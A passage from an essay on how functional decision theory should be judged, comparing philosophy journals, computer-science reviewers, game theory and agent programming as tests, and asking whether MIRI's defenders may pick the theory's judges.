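His conclusions resemble FDT's, but he built on Hofstadter and on papers that the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy published in 1992 and 2000. Tennenholtz's program equilibria also predate FDT. Researchers could therefore reach some of FDT's most attractive results without it. That counts in favour of the general idea that choices can be linked without one causing the other, since people with different aims found it workable. It gives less support to FDT itself, because none of these results depends on the claim that a rational agent chooses the output of a mathematical function.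 The results also don't support refusing a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived.

### Comparing the tests

Each kind of judge is good at finding particular mistakes. One test in the table, programming an agent and seeing what it does, doesn't depend on a discipline's approval.

| Test | Errors it can catch | Merit it can miss | Do its judges share FDT's aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy journal | Bad arguments, misdescribed rivals, missing literature | Usefulness for designing AI | Yes, if the aim is a theory of rational choice |
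| Commissioned review by computer scientists | Gaps in proofs, results that are easy or already known | Ideas that matter only in combination with later ones | Advisers on AI risk do; outside professors may not |
| Statistical modelling | Undefined measures, hidden causal assumptions | Links between choices that aren't causal | Only in part |
| Game theory | Reasoning that fails when everyone uses it | Advice about imperfect predictors | In part, for problems with several agents |
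| Programming an agent | Instructions too vague to carry out | Whether the behaviour is rational | Yes, if the aim is design |

FDT's most serious gap is that it lacks a method for working out what depends on an agent's decision. Programming an agent seems the best way to test this, since a computer needs explicit instructions. But the programmer can specify the dependencies by hand, as Topper did in the number-guessing game. A harder test would give an agent a predictor's code or track record and leave it to work out the dependencies. Success would show engineers that FDT can be made usable, although Schwarz could still consider the agent's choices irrational.

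### Whether a theory may choose its own judges

FDT's defenders can fairly ask for judges who understand what the theory is for. A computer science professor may be able to say how hard a theorem is without knowing whether it helps with AI risk. Yudkowsky made a stronger point before the 2016 reviews, in comments that Soares later published. He expected that any technique eventually used in a safe AI would have a very simple core, and that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with it themselves. He gave Pearl's causal models as an example of a simple idea with complicated consequences. If he is right, the time a graduate student would need to reproduce a result is a poor measure of its value.

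But a trivial result would get the same review, so someone who expects outsiders to be unimpressed by good work needs another way to find out when the work is bad. There is also a risk that only people who already share MIRI's outlook will seem qualified to judge it. According to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, one source of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy was that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new, more principled methods. People who share that pessimism will value MIRI's research more highly. If only their opinions count, approval is almost guaranteed, and MIRI can't learn from outsiders when it is wrong.

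Well-informed judges are also often not very independent. Christiano understood MIRI's work better than most reviewers, but he had collaborated with its researchers, and Open Philanthropy chose newer papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest. *What are examples of EA work being reviewed by non-EA researchers?* (Gertler 2020) ran into the same problem when it asked for outside assessments of research from the effective altruism (EA) movement. Someone suggested Schwarz's referee report and MacAskill's critique of FDT. Gertler said Schwarz's report was exactly what he wanted, but he was less sure about MacAskill, a founder of the movement, though he saw no sign that MacAskill had been lenient toward the theory.

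MIRI accepted some outside verdicts. Soares published forecasts that turned out partly wrong, and he admitted mistakes. MIRI also depended on funders, who could stop paying if the case for its research didn't improve. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves chose a philosophy journal for FDT. The objection that philosophers were the wrong judges is less convincing because defenders are raising it after the verdict, though the journal may still have been a poor choice.

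How much say a theory's supporters should have also depends on what is being judged. People who know about AI safety should judge whether FDT matters for it, and they will disagree. Judging whether Joyce's theorem covers FDT doesn't require that knowledge, so Schwarz could be right about the theorem without caring about AI.
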